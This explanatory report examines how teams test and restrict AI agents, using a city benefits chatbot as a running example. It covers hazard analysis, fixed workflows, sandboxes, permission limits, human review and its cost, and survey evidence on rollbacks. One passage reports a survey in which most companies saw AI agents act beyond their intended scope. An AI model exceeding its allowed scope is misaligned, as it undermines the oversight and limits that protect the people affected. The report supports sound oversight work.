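The city could at least measure its own progress. Suppose caseworkers find faults in 21 of 100 random conversations before the team changes the chatbot and 12 of 100 afterwards. If the changes had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in 12. With the same rates in two samples of 200, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The team would need new conversations for the second sample, since it has already fixed the chatbot's answers to the old ones.

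### Starting from the harm

Reading conversations reveals only faults that have already happened. One data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues derives tests from system theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The team lists the outcomes it wants to avoid, works out which hazards could lead to them, and turns each hazard into a requirement to test.

For the city, one such outcome is that an eligible family goes without food stamps. The hazard is a reply that wrongly discourages them, and the requirement is that the chatbot never does this. Each requirement can also suggest a limit:

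| Requirement | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never discourage an eligible family from applying | Rerun saved questions about savings and income | Send every "you don't qualify" reply to a caseworker first |
| Confirm only appointments that exist | Compare replies with a test calendar | Let the booking program write the confirmation |
| Never reveal another household's records | Have testers ask for other people's records | Give the chatbot access only to the user's own file |

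A team can do this before it has any users, and it may think of a rare disaster that wouldn't appear in 100 conversations. But it will miss harms that nobody imagines, such as a patronising tone, so it still needs to read real conversations. One person's recommendation is weak evidence, and the interviews didn't measure whether products tested this way fail less often.

### How limits make up for weak tests

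Pan and colleagues noticed what they call a paradox. Developers consider reliability their biggest problem and few have a test set, yet their agents are in daily use. The researchers' explanation is that teams restrict the agents in several ways:

- Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed fixed the order of the work in advance. The agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks.
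- Some teams restrict access, as with the agent that writes bug reports but can't change a live system. Another agent has only the permissions of the person using it.
- Some agents make changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and the changes have to pass automatic checks before they reach the real one.
- Agents that serve customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.
- About half of the agents in the survey (52%) mainly served the organisation's own employees.

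Of the 60 agents for which developers answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Interviewees limited steps because long tasks were slow as well as out of caution, and some agents may have needed only a few steps to finish their task. A step can be anything from a search to a change in a customer's account, so ten steps may be very safe for one agent and risky for another.

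Stopping for a check can help a great deal if the person checks well. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The table shows how often the whole job would be right if a person looked at the work after every ten steps and corrected any errors they noticed:

| Who checks | Whole job correct |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36% |
| A reviewer who catches 14% of faulty batches | 42% |
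| A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty batches | 83% |

The 14% figure is close to the rate at which Claude Code testers rejected a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer that inattentive would interrupt the agent five times per job for very little benefit.

Companies outside the technology industry also use limits. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for electrical grid planning, while engineers check the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, a chain of 70 to 80 specialised agents helps draft credit memos, and staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica notes that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. These examples show that limits are common but don't measure how many errors they prevent.

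### What limits cost

The most obvious drawback of human review is the labour it requires. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, people still verified 69% of decisions made by AI agents, APMdigest reports. If the city's caseworkers checked 69% of the chatbot's 10,000 daily replies at one minute each, they would need 115 hours a day. Limiting review to fewer replies would take much less time. If 500 replies a day tell residents that they don't qualify, checking only those for three minutes each would take 25 hours, which is still about three full-time jobs.

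Limits can also make a product less useful. Lorica describes a conversation in which a Lyft engineer warned that a tightly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft requires its agents to pass fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't prescribe every step the agents take. The city could similarly forbid the chatbot to declare anyone ineligible but let it ask questions in any order. A fixed list of five questions might work for most residents but fail a parent whose child lives in two homes.

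Some limits also don't address the most important fault. The chatbot can't change anyone's benefits, but a family that believes a wrong answer may not apply for them. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of agents in their survey retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can only read such data may still reveal it to the wrong person.

Limits protect less as a product gets more freedom. Suppose the city wants its chatbot to fill in and submit whole applications. The work no longer follows one fixed order, because each household needs different documents. Caseworkers have to approve either many more actions or much larger pieces of work, and both make errors easier to miss. The users are now members of the public, who may not recognize a wrong answer. If the city has relied on limits until then, it has no tests for the new tasks, since the chatbot was never allowed to do them.

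Teams also have to check that their limits work. A model may fail to follow a prompt that tells it not to change records, while an account without permission to change them blocks the attempt. In a survey by the research firm EMA, nearly two-thirds of companies had seen agents go beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That result doesn't show how often this happened, or whether the agents got past a technical barrier or only failed to follow an instruction.

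Many organisations are giving their systems more freedom anyway. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87% in the title is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because people with good controls may also want better ones.

### Do teams that test more have better products?

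Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies using evaluation tools put nearly six times as many AI projects into production. The report uses platform usage data from more than 20,000 customers, so it doesn't depend on people's memories. But Databricks sells evaluation tools, and its figure doesn't show that the tools caused the difference.

Suppose a large company starts 60 projects and launches 12, while a small one starts ten and launches two. The large company has launched six times as many, but both have launched one in five. If large companies are more likely to buy evaluation tools, the tools will appear to help even if they do nothing. Databricks found a bigger ratio, more than 12 to one, for companies using its governance tools, as one would expect if its biggest customers used more of everything. The figure also counts only launches, and a launched product may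 still be unreliable.

Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) describes a survey of 360 organisations. Those that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to report getting high value from generative AI, and those that had expanded its use beyond low-risk tasks and trusted users were 3.3 times as likely. These results may not show that either practice increases value. A simpler explanation for the second is that organisations expand the use of AI that already works, and success could also give them more money for assessments. If both results were causal, the survey would support loosening limits about as strongly as it supports testing.

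Counting failures instead of value creates a different problem, because teams that look harder find more faults. Here is an invented example with two teams of the same size:

| | Team that tests little | Team that tests a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations a month | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share the team notices | 3% | 10% |
| Faults it reports in a survey | 30 | 60 |

The second team has the better product but reports twice as many faults.

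This may have happened in a 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells customer messaging services. UC Today's *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* covers answers from 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Customer Experience Dive reports that 81% of organisations with mature governance, meaning well-developed rules and oversight, had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% overall.

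Sinch has explained this in two conflicting ways. According to TechRadar, the company suggested that mature organisations detect failures sooner. But Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, told UC Today that if governance were the solution, "the most mature teams would roll back less, not more." The data fit both explanations, but mature organisations may also just have more agents, and the survey counted any organisation that had withdrawn at least one. If each agent has a 20% chance of withdrawal, the chance of withdrawing at least one is 74% for an organisation with six agents and 83% for one with eight.

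A fair comparison would need the same people to look for faults in the same way in every product. For example, 40 cities with similar chatbots could draw lots, with 20 adopting the testing procedure immediately and the others six months later. Just before the second group started, caseworkers who didn't know which city was in which group would grade 200 random conversations from each city. Drawing lots would make it unlikely that the larger or more careful cities all ended up in one group. None of the surveys or accounts cited here made such a comparison, so the evidence for testing is less direct. Tests can clearly find faults that people then fix, but nobody has shown how much more dependable the typical product becomes.

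### What the fall from 75% to 56% can show

In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of agent-deploying companies that let automated test results alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Plumb gives a fuller breakdown for August:

| Position | All 140 respondents | Those whose organisations deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
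| Building towards it within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Don't deploy autonomous agents | 16% | |

The share expecting to keep human review had been only 20% in July. Random variation alone probably doesn't explain the change. About 118 of the August respondents worked in organisations that deploy agents. Renascence puts the July sample at 108, so if the same proportion deployed agents, about 91 of them did. A 19-point fall between random samples of those sizes would have a 95% range of roughly 6 to 32 points.

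But the samples weren't random. A change in who answered probably explains the 28-point jump in use of OpenAI's evaluation tools over the same month, and could also explain the 19-point fall.

Whether there is a trend depends on which companies the June survey counted. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 157 companies allowed such releases or were building towards them. If that figure covers only companies with agents, the share rose from 67% in June to 75%, then fell to 56%. If it covers all 157, and 16% had no agents, as in August, the June share among companies with agents was about 79%, and the share declined over the three months.

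The answers don't measure trust very well either. In June only one company in 20 fully trusted automated evaluation, far fewer than allowed or planned releases without human review. A company can reasonably rely on a test to approve a change to a help page but not a change to the payment system. The 56% also combines current practice with plans, so part of the fall could come from companies that dropped a plan without changing their daily work.

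Plumb thinks companies may be using automated tests to inform decisions but not to make them. That would explain why more of them use the tools while fewer decide by the results alone. Companies that test more may also find more faults and become more cautious, which would be a good sign. But the rise was in the use of one supplier's tools, and some companies may have switched from a competitor without testing more. To tell these explanations apart, VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies repeatedly and check whether those that adopted the tools became more cautious.

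### Deciding when to loosen a limit

Human approval can give a team the evidence it needs to require approval less often. Suppose a city's caseworkers must review every reply about appointments and every reply that tells a resident they don't qualify. The city records each rejection and has a second caseworker recheck some of the approved replies to estimate how many errors the first caseworker misses.

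If caseworkers find no errors in 1,000 replies of each kind, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3% for both, or 0.6% if they notice only half of the errors. For appointments, the city could reasonably switch from checking every reply to reading a small sample, because a resident can correct a wrong time. But if the city sends 500 replies a day telling people they don't qualify, an error rate of 0.6% would wrongly turn away three households a day. The city might keep checking all of those replies, even though both kinds had the same test results.
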